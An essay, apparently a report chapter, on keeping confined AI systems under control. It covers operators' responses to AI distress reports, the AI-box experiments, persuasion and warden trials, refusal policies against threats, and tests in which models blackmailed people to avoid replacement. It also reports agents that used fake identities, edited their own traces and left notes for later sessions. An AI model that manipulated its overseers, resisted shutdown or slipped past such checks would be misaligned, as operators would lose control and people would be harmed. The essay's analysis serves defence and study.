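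Anthropic has taken several steps of this kind, though mostly for models in ordinary use rather than confined ones. According to Fortune (2026), unlike other laboratories, it has an internal team that examines whether advanced AI could be conscious. Its practices give models several ways to be heard, but none lets a model decide what happens next.

| Channel | Who receives the message | What Anthropic offers | What it withholds |
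|---|---|---|---|
| Objections during a task | The people Claude is working for | Freedom to raise concerns or decline | Freedom to take drastic action alone |
| Retirement interviews | Anthropic staff | A permanent record of the model's preferences | Any general commitment to act on them |
| Claude Opus 3's essays | Staff, then the public | Publication without edits, with few vetoes | Endorsement, or the same offer to every model |
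| Welfare interviews | Another AI, staff and outside assessors | Published findings and low-cost changes where possible | Acceptance of the model's statements as proof |

In its retirement commitments, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It is less clear whether the promise covers an early version that only ran in a test sandbox.

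Promising to keep a confined AI's weights is one of the easiest commitments operators can make. They can then truthfully tell the AI that a shutdown won't destroy it, which may give it less reason to resist. The promise also doesn't widen the AI's access.

Anthropic first tried a retirement interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was generally neutral about its retirement, but it asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote an interview protocol and published a support page. Both requests were easy to grant, so the pilot is weak evidence of how the company would respond to one that was harder to grant.

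Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company kept the model available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. In its interview, the model had asked to share its "musings, insights, or creative works" without having to respond to a user. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company planned to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. An employee reviews each essay and posts it by hand.

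Operators of a confined AI could copy this arrangement, because it gives the model an audience but no internet access. However, the readers are members of the public with no training or supervision. That may be acceptable for a model from 2024 that people already know well, but a new and more persuasive one could use such essays to build support for its release.

### Reports of distress

Operators also have a moral reason to answer in good faith. If a confined AI can suffer, operators who ignore its complaints may be seriously wronging it, and perhaps many copies of it at once, while listening needlessly would waste only a little time. This reasoning supports measures that take little time or effort even when the chance of suffering is small, but it does not support release, which could harm many people.

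It is hard to find out whether a complaint reflects anything real. For its welfare assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 interview the model roughly 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation. Mythos Preview rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2 per cent of its answers, neutral in 20.9 per cent and mildly positive in 33.8 per cent. It was consistently negative about abusive users and about its lack of a say in its own training and deployment.

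Anthropic also commissioned an independent assessment from Eleos AI Research. By Anthropic's account, Eleos found the model less suggestible than earlier ones and calm about its own nature, though it hedged heavily when asked about its experience. The model consistently asked for lasting memory, more knowledge of itself and a weaker tendency to hedge. Anthropic thinks these findings largely support its own, but it corrected its summary of them the day after publication.

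A request for lasting memory conflicts with the resets that protect operators from a long campaign of persuasion. An organisation can record the request and explain truthfully why it refuses. It should also recognise that a harmless AI and a scheming one could both have good reason to ask.

Models' reports about themselves are weak evidence because developers shape what models say. Mythos Preview raised this problem itself in 83 per cent of the interviews. When the interviewer asked why, it usually answered that Anthropic had an interest in what the reports said.

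Anthropic has slightly more confidence in these reports than in those of earlier models. Leading questions swayed Mythos Preview less, and its answers were less formulaic. Its statements also tended to match internal activity associated with emotions. But training could make a model consistently wrong about itself, and a scheming model could tell a consistent story. The internal measurements do not depend on what the model says, but they may reflect the emotions of any character in the text, including the user. Anthropic does not treat them as evidence for or against conscious experience.

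Some critics think the interviews start from the wrong assumption. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues argue in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that presenting an AI as something close to a person is itself harmful. They want Anthropic to base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. Their argument is a reason for companies to describe their models carefully, but operators can investigate a complaint without claiming that a person made it.

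### Promises that a plea cannot enlarge

An AI can influence operators through their sympathy. If operators respond whenever an AI reports distress, it has a reason to report distress when doing so serves its goals. A sincere report can also move a reader to act, as LaMDA's words moved Blake Lemoine.

Operators can reduce this risk by deciding what they will offer before any message arrives. They might promise to record every objection, answer it truthfully within a week, preserve the model's weights and have a panel consider whether to stop the task. They would also state that no message can lead to release or wider access. Since a more moving plea would get the AI nothing extra, it would have less reason to try to sway its reader. If the operators make one exception for a moving message, the AI has reason to expect another.

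The people who hear the AI's objections and conduct interviews with it, like those who read its other messages, should have no power to release it. They should not control the honesty tags either, because anyone the AI persuaded could use them to make a promise the organisation never approved. Somebody else can check the wording of a promise and whether the organisation can keep it.

Good faith does not require operators to reveal facts that might help the AI escape. They can say "We will not discuss the security of this system", which is true and uninformative. The scripted replies described earlier are also in good faith, as long as every statement in them is true. If a reply says the organisation will decide by Thursday, somebody has to make sure it does, because the AI may later have to judge a more important promise by whether the organisation kept that one.

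## Whether people can resist a persuasive AI

In all but the strictest procedures described so far, someone reads text that the confined AI was free to compose. The safety of these procedures therefore depends partly on how well people can resist a skilled persuader. Some writers think that people can't resist a superintelligence, and that no procedure will change this.

### The view that no procedure will hold

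The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use a superhuman machine's results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only limited contact with their masters, who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that, over what felt like years to the prisoner, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

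If an AI thinks about a million times faster than a human, a reader who spends one minute on a reply gives it almost two years to plan its next message, and a 24-hour delay gives it more than 2,700 years. Operators can prevent this by pausing the AI's computer while they think. The AI's advantage while it is running is harder to remove, because it could still put years of thought into a single page.

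The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that people are the weak point, however much security surrounds the machine. "Humans are not secure", he wrote, and a mind that thinks both faster and better than a human one can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he responded to the common objection that a gatekeeper can always say no. He answered that people who can't think of an argument that would convince them have learned only that their own search hasn't found one. That is a good reason not to rely on a gatekeeper's confidence, but it doesn't show that every reader could be persuaded.

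Defenders of procedures can accept much of this and still want precautions, because the systems operators face usually have limited, though unknown, persuasive ability. In Turchin's calculation of accumulated risk, a precaution that halved the danger of each use would raise the chance of getting safely through 10,000 uses from about 37 to 61 per cent. Staff also learn from failed attempts, because an AI that tries to talk its way out reveals something about its goals.

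This reply is much weaker if the AI can tell in advance whether an attempt will succeed. It could behave well until it was sure of success, so a long record of harmless conversations would not reassure operators. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether persuasive ability will grow gradually enough for operators to see small failures before a disastrous one.

### The AI-box experiments

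Yudkowsky tested the claim that a gatekeeper can always refuse to release an AI. He played the AI in private text chats with volunteer gatekeepers. In March 2002 he promised Nathan Russell $10 if Russell kept him in the box. In July he played against David McFadzean for $20. Both gatekeepers released him.

The only rules in those two games were that the players would talk for at least two hours and keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol for later games. The person playing the AI may use any argument but may not offer real rewards or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not win. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced, but must keep talking until the agreed time is up.

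Other rules remove most of the protections that an organisation would use.

| | In the game | With separated roles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One gatekeeper, who may not consult anybody | People who have not read the AI's message |
| Asking for time to think | The game skips to the end of the wait | A real delay, during which staff can investigate |
| Testing what the AI claims | The AI player supplies the result | An engineer runs the test |
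| Ending the conversation | Not before the minimum time | At any point |

Yudkowsky chose these rules to test people who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, so a loss by the gatekeeper is weak evidence of how an organisation with a procedure would fare. He suggested variants in which the AI has to convince a committee, or in which the gatekeeper could physically release it but has no right to, and left them for others to run.

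Some people then offered him much larger sums, such as $5,000, if he could convince them. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In total, three of the five gatekeepers released him.

Other people have since played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player known as Tuxedage reported a game in each role, after losing an earlier one. Tuxedage found Yudkowsky's rules lacking in several ways and modified them, which makes the later games harder to compare with the first ones. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a defeat from the Gatekeeper's side.

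These games are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. If all of Yudkowsky's opponents had the same chance of releasing him, three releases in five games would be compatible with any chance from about 15 to 95 per cent. The gatekeepers were also volunteers. The first two were sure they could resist, and Yudkowsky thought the three who played for high stakes were mainly curious. Players in later games decide whether to write about them, so nobody knows how many games have gone unreported.

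Yudkowsky wanted the transcripts kept secret so that critics could not read one and insist that they would have held out. But secrecy makes the results harder to interpret, because no one can check whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real operator or to one that works only in a game.

Using a human player biases the result in both directions. A person is presumably much less persuasive than a superintelligence, so the games may overstate how well gatekeepers can resist. But the gatekeepers also knew that they were talking to a man and that releasing him would harm nobody, which may have made them more willing to give in. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do count against the claim that text alone could never persuade someone who has firmly decided to refuse.

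### Trials with real language models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI's persuasive ability directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

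In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the participants' ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

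| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the last test, they spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The improvement after coaching was not statistically significant.

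If champion debaters are less persuasive than current models, a colleague who plays the AI in a drill will usually be a poor stand-in.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of factual claims was a good predictor of how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true.

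Operators could copy this restriction by limiting the length of replies and delaying them. This would only partly help, because the restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points, about 70 per cent of its unrestricted effect. The result also bears on Yudkowsky's argument. These models were more persuasive than people because they supplied more material than people could. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of a short argument that overwhelms whoever reads it, though a more capable AI might still find one.

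Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A reader's sense that a confined AI seems honest is therefore a poor reason to skip an engineer's check.

The fourth experiment measured a small real action, which was how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the comparison group. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group.

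When the team contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on opinions, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In 2025, Hackenburg's group compared eight persuasion strategies in British political conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, and the team reused that approach in the newer opinion studies. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people answer quiz and forecasting questions while a persuader tried to influence them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people with a financial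 incentive to succeed, whether it argued for the truth or for a falsehood, and its influence changed how much the quiz takers earned.

### How far these participants are from an operator

An average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale does not show how likely a gatekeeper is to release an AI. Participants were free to change their minds about housing or taxes, whereas a gatekeeper has a fixed instruction and may be fired for ignoring it. The gatekeeper also knows that the messages come from an AI and has reason to distrust it.

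Other differences make the operator's position worse. Participants talked to the AI for 15 minutes, but an operator may read the same AI's messages for months. The AI also needs to persuade only one person once, whereas the trials measured an average. The trials tested opinions about public policy, which are presumably weaker than a trained gatekeeper's resolve. But among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after a single conversation with the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

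Knowing the subject helped a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An operator who understands the system may be slightly harder to mislead about it, although the AI may have more information about some parts of it than anyone reading its messages.

None of these trials recruited staff at an AI laboratory, and there appears to be no published trial of how well such staff resist persuasion by a confined AI. Experiments in which models attempt blackmail use fictional targets, so they measure what models will try but not whether real people give in.

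### Warnings and labels

Two teams tested whether people resist persuasion better when they know what kind of system they are talking to. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants before a conversation that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade and may select facts to favour one side. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared such information with the simple "AI-generated" label that European rules encourage.

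| Defence | Participants | Shift without it (points) | Shift with it (points) | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short warning about persuasion | 3,208 Americans | 8.4 | About half as much | Orchinik and Rand |
| An "AI-generated" label | 1,500 British adults in three groups | 12.6 | 13.1 | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| The label plus the chatbot's instructions | The same trial | 12.6 | 6.3 | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

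The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent knew in every group, including among people who saw no label. An operator also knows this, so labelling a confined AI's output as machine-written is unlikely to protect anyone.

Telling participants about the chatbot's purpose cut its influence in half. The researchers could do this because they had written its instructions. An organisation can't describe a confined AI's hidden aims, and often confines the AI because it doesn't know them. In one of the American trials, Orchinik and Rand told some people which side the AI would argue for, and this worked no better than the general warning. A general warning such as "This AI may be trying to influence you" might therefore provide much of the benefit.

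The estimate for that warning has a margin of error from about 37 to 60 per cent, and the study has not been peer reviewed. It compares warned people with unwarned people, but most operators already know that the AI may try to influence them. They may therefore have this protection before any training begins, in which case they would need something else to deal with the remaining half of the effect.

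Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that repetition may also weaken warnings. Their participants saw the notice once, whereas an operator might see it hundreds of times. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), people often disregard a warning that interrupts them in the middle of a task, but pay more attention if it comes at a quieter moment. An organisation could show its warning before the reader opens the message, when they are not yet occupied with its argument.

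### Advance training

Training people to resist manipulation often draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He compared persuasion to infection and proposed that people who have met a weakened form of an argument are better able to resist the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the idea to AI and recommends that people experience an AI's failures for themselves, because a description may not prepare them.

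Most of the evidence comes from studies of misinformation. *AI Watchdog* describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier results) covering 33 experiments with 37,075 people. Inoculation made them better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In another five studies, with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation helped participants recognise it, but improved their judgement of what was true only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

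That distinction matters to a reader of a confined AI's messages, because someone who can name a manipulative technique may still believe the claim that came with it. Most of the studies also used fixed material, such as social media posts. In a conversation, an AI can mix one manipulative reply with many helpful ones, and it can try something else when its first approach fails. It is unclear how much of the training would carry over.

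Seeing the particular AI make mistakes may help more. In the quiz experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues, people became less willing to follow the AI over repeated interactions, once its unreliability became clear. An organisation that checks a sample of a confined AI's answers could show readers the errors it finds, although a sample can easily miss a single important lie.

### A second AI that advises the reader

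The experiment closest to an operator's work tested decisions rather than opinions. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately advised them when it suspected manipulation but could not block anything.

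Participants' decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The first figure somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because it includes participants who would have chosen the same option anyway. The difference between the two figures is better evidence, because wardens were assigned at random.

One of the decisions resembled a confined AI's request for wider access. An AI helping to build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the participant's home directory, which holds a user's files. The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 39 percentage points. In the hiring task, the reduction was 19 points and was not statistically significant.

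The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the appropriate decision. But in the website task, these participants seldom refused outright and usually suggested something narrower, such as uploading one particular file. An operator could do the same with a request that might be genuine.

The warden was a weaker model than the AI it watched, which is encouraging because an organisation will rarely have a trusted AI as capable as the one it has confined. But the manipulative AI was not trying to deceive the warden. A confined AI that knew about this safeguard could tailor its messages to both the operator and the warden, and a warden built by the same developer might share some of the confined AI's blind spots.

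Wachowiak and colleagues also gave the manipulative AI a profile of some participants' personalities and knowledge. This made no significant difference, and the estimates ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better depending on the task. The study had too few participants for this result to show that operators can safely let a confined AI learn about its readers.

### Delay and group decisions

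Delaying decisions and making them in groups are among the most common safeguards in proposals for confined AI, but the trials provide very little evidence about either. Participants gave their opinion or made their choice during the conversation or just after it, and each decided alone.

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that persuasion fades over months. Earlier studies found effects that lasted for weeks, so a reader who waits 24 hours will probably still believe most of what the AI persuaded them of. A delay is more likely to help by giving the reader time for checks like the engineer's. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by asking some participants to decide at once and others the next day, with or without access to independent information.

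Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI outperformed human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, which divided participants by traits such as age, politics and personality. This gives some reason to doubt that two readers from different backgrounds would fail independently under a two-person rule, though it does not show that the same argument works on everybody.

### Two people outside the trials

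Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had more at stake than a survey participant when he claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and advocated for it. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

If that is right, the failure rate among these readers was well under 1 per cent, for a model much weaker than current ones. The rate may still be too high for a large organisation, where hundreds of people may read a model's output and any of them can contact a journalist. Lemoine was persuaded even though he worked as a tester.

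In the other case, an AI did set out to influence somebody. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents (AIs that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in a cybersecurity test at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), there were 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

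In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

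The agents were not strictly confined, because AISI had deliberately given them open internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The maintainer was in some ways less prepared than an operator would be, since nobody had said that the contributor was an AI under test. But the maintainer routinely inspected code before accepting it. A reviewer who judges the code itself has less need to judge whether its supporters are sincere. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. This is the same principle as sending an AI's claim to an engineer who has not read its argument.

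One refusal does not establish how often maintainers would refuse, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The incident led security specialists to warn against approvals that depend on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). Adding more people does not fully solve the problem, because the agent had invented people to agree with it. If a confined AI gained access to a messaging service, it could pose as a second reader or as a colleague who had already approved its request. An organisation therefore has to verify the identity of everyone who approves a decision, using more than a name in a chat window.

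The runs also showed that resetting an AI's memory between sessions does not help much if the AI can leave notes where the next session can read them. One agent left public messages with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

### A trial of trained readers

The most useful missing experiment would compare trained readers who follow a real protocol with untrained readers. Researchers could recruit people who do similar work, such as security reviewers and model testers, and randomly assign them to receive training, a protocol, both, or neither. This would show whether the protocol protects untrained readers, which matters because new and temporary staff will sometimes read the messages.

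Each reader would work with an AI for several weeks. Some of its requests for wider access would be justified, and others would serve a hidden goal that the researchers had given it. Readers would know that some requests were tests but not which ones, and any access they granted would be only to a harmless copy of a system. The researchers would mainly measure the share of unjustified requests that readers granted. They would also count the justified requests that readers refused, because a group that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless.

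The number of readers needed depends on how often people fail. If training and a protocol together reduced failures as much as the warden did, from about 65 to 30 per cent, 31 people in each of the two groups would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If untrained readers failed only 10 per cent of the time and the safeguards halved this, researchers would need about 435 in each group. One laboratory probably couldn't recruit that many, so several would have to take part.

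Two further comparisons would address the disputes about delay and the number of approvers. Within the protocol groups, researchers could randomize whether a decision waits for 24 hours and whether one person or two must approve it. Comparing one approver with two would show how far readers' weaknesses overlap.

No such trial can show how people would do against a superintelligence, but researchers could repeat it with each more capable model, using the same rules and new readers. If failures rose steadily, laboratories would have some warning of when to stop letting people read free text. If readers did well against one model and very badly against the next, that would support Yudkowsky's view that good results with weaker systems are no basis for trust.

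## Whether the reply should depend on what the message says

If readers cannot reliably resist a persuasive AI, an organisation could decide in advance to give every message the same response. Suppose staff answer each unsolicited message with "Received" and change nothing else. The AI then gains nothing by making its messages more persuasive. But staff would also ignore a true report that a cooling system is failing, or a complaint from an AI that really is suffering.

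One compromise is to use a fixed response only where a mistake would be hard to undo. A message could lead staff to investigate a claim or pause the AI, but no message alone could widen the AI's access. The AI could still waste people's time or interrupt a test it wanted to avoid. Whether this influence matters depends on whether the message is a threat, an offer, a plea or a warning.

### Why a policy of refusal can prevent threats

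A threat tells the operators that the AI will cause harm unless they do what it wants. Making one is risky for the AI, because it reveals hostility and may lead to a shutdown. The AI can expect to gain only if

*p* × *G* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that somebody yields, *G* is what the AI gains if they do, and *C* is what making the threat costs it. If release is worth 1,000 points to the AI and the threat costs 10, the threat pays when the chance of yielding is above 1 per cent. If the operators never yield, the left side is zero and even a tiny cost makes the threat a bad idea.

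Threats have to carry some penalty for the AI, because an AI that loses nothing by trying may as well threaten people who almost never give in. An organisation might therefore pause the AI after every threat. Everyone the AI can reach also has to refuse. In a team of 50 people who would each give in with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent, which is enough to make the threat worthwhile for the AI in this example. Separating roles helps because it leaves most of those people with nothing to concede.

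Operators can refuse threats and still accept trades that benefit both sides, but the two can look alike. Suppose an AI is corrupting files and offers to stop in return for more computing time. If it started in order to get something for stopping, the offer is a threat, and accepting it rewards the damage. If it would have corrupted the files anyway, the trade might leave both sides better off. Operators will seldom know which is true, so the safer rule is never to give a confined AI anything in return for stopping harm.

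An AI could try to defeat the policy by committing itself first, so that it would carry out its threat even if it gained nothing. If the two sides made opposite commitments, both would lose. Operators can usually commit first, because they can adopt their policy before they start the AI. They can also decline to study any proof that the AI has committed itself, since a commitment can't influence people who never learn of it.

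The policy deters only an AI that believes it. In the example above, an AI that puts the chance of yielding at 2 per cent will make the threat even if the true chance is zero. A confined AI has little evidence of the true chance, because it cannot see how staff dealt with earlier threats, and a reset erases its memory of its own failed threats. It may also reason that any organisation would claim never to yield, whether or not it was true. The honesty policies described earlier might help if the AI trusted them.

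### The threat to simulate the gatekeeper

In 2010 Armstrong described a thought experiment about a threat that needs no access to the outside world. A boxed AI tells its gatekeeper, Dave, that unless he releases it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself. It will put each copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and if a copy refuses to release it, the AI will torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

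If there are three million copies with exactly Dave's experiences, he seems to have no evidence that he is the original. He might put the chance that he is at about one in three million, and releasing the AI would then look like self-defence.

One reply is that Dave cannot be one of the copies because they do not exist yet. The AI said it would run them if he refused, and he has not refused. The AI can counter this by claiming that it predicted his answer and has already run the copies.

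Others doubt that the AI could carry out the threat. A typed conversation holds far too little information to reconstruct a brain. The torture would add up to three billion years of experience, so to finish within an hour the AI would have to run about 26 trillion human minds at normal speed, and Dave could switch it off before then. This is reassuring if he is outside the box, but a copy would find the same argument reassuring even though the AI had invented the computers it knew about.

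The AI also has little reason to carry out its threat. Once Dave has refused, torturing copies of him would use computing power and gain the AI nothing. Making a false threat takes almost no effort, and Dave cannot check it. Anybody could make a similar threat, including a human who threatened to imagine Dave suffering unless he handed over $100. Armstrong anticipated this objection by asking readers to consider an AI they know to be trustworthy, which would carry out the threat because it had said it would.

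The policy of refusal survives this change best. If Dave always resets an AI that threatens him, an AI that can simulate him accurately will foresee the reset and have no reason to make the threat. The policy fails only against an AI that is mistaken about Dave or committed to making the threat regardless. Even then he has a strong reason to refuse, because an AI willing to torture millions of minds inside a box could do much worse with the world's computers.

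An organisation can avoid most of this puzzle by making sure that the person at the console cannot release the AI. A perfect copy of that person would also believe it could not release the AI, so the threat would not persuade either of them to do so.

### What models did when they faced replacement

Tests in 2025 showed that language models would send both pleas and threats. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes asking the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model preferred ethical means of avoiding replacement, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. When its only choices were blackmail or acceptance, it attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even though the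 emails said that its replacement shared its values.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports a similar test of 16 models from several developers, run 100 times on each. The model oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. It learned that an executive was hiding an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version, the model also had instructions to promote American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. In another, it had no such goal, and the emails described a successor with the same priorities.

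| Model | Blackmail with a goal conflict and a planned replacement | Blackmail with a planned replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

No model attempted blackmail in a control version where it faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict. When told not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still attempted blackmail 37 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent.

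The scenario was highly artificial. Anthropic had revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody above him was reachable and that his likely successors agreed with him. They also mentioned the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have suggested that the model was supposed to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a confined AI would threaten its operators in ordinary work.

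The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. These statements may not reflect what it believed, but the gap makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as an act put on for testers.

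The scenario also exposes a weakness in a policy of refusal. The AI threatened one person with a private loss, which that person could avoid by giving away something that belonged to the company. A frightened employee may quietly yield even if the organisation is determined never to. The organisation can reduce this risk by passing any decision about the AI to somebody else as soon as the AI threatens a member of staff, and by promising not to punish people for a secret they report.

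### Threats that nobody calculated

The main experiments did not vary whether the model expected its target to refuse, so they do not show whether a known policy of refusing would have deterred it. Later research gives some reason to doubt that these models were weighing possible gains and losses at all.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that four models, including Qwen3-235B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote before they attempted blackmail in the same scenario. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the idea came back later in the reasoning, they removed it again. Sentences about self-preservation stayed out after one to four removals, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

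A model that writes "My survival comes first" may therefore be justifying a decision it reached in another way. But the method tests only what the model wrote, and a motive could influence the decision without appearing in the text. Since planning did matter, information that made the plan look useless might still have changed the outcome.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected a fictional AI to behave. In a related test about sabotaging research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. An AI acting out a story may make a threat because it seems to fit the plot,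 even if the threat cannot succeed. Operators should still refuse and check whether the AI could carry out the threat, since a threat made without calculation can do just as much damage.

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in the original test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. This is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because they had trained on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Anthropic also says that its methods cannot yet rule out catastrophic action by a model acting on its own.

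*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a policy of refusal did not protect one person. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. It could do so because it had its own route to the public. A confined AI would have to find a route first, so operators who receive a threat should check the AI's channels before they consider a reply.

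### Offers that operators can and cannot check

An AI that offers a cure for a disease is asking its operators to believe that the cure works and to give it something in return. The operators can separate these requests by having the AI describe the cure first, which requires no extra access if it already has one. If the AI says it can finish the work only after release, the operators have nothing to test and should treat the offer as worthless.

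How much a test can establish depends on the product. A program can check a formal proof completely, and an engineer can confirm a security flaw by reproducing it. A drug is harder to check, because people have to make it and give it to patients before they learn much. If 3,000 volunteers take the drug and none suffers serious harm, the trial supports 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take it, up to about 10,000 could still suffer serious harm. A hostile AI could also deliberately design the drug to have a delayed side effect, like the one in the earlier cancer example, that the trial would miss.

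The people who run the test should receive the chemical structure without the AI's explanation of why it is safe. They can also ask independent chemists to derive the same treatment by a method the chemists understand, using the AI's version only as a hint about where to look. This takes longer and gives up some of the benefit, but the result no longer depends on trusting the AI.

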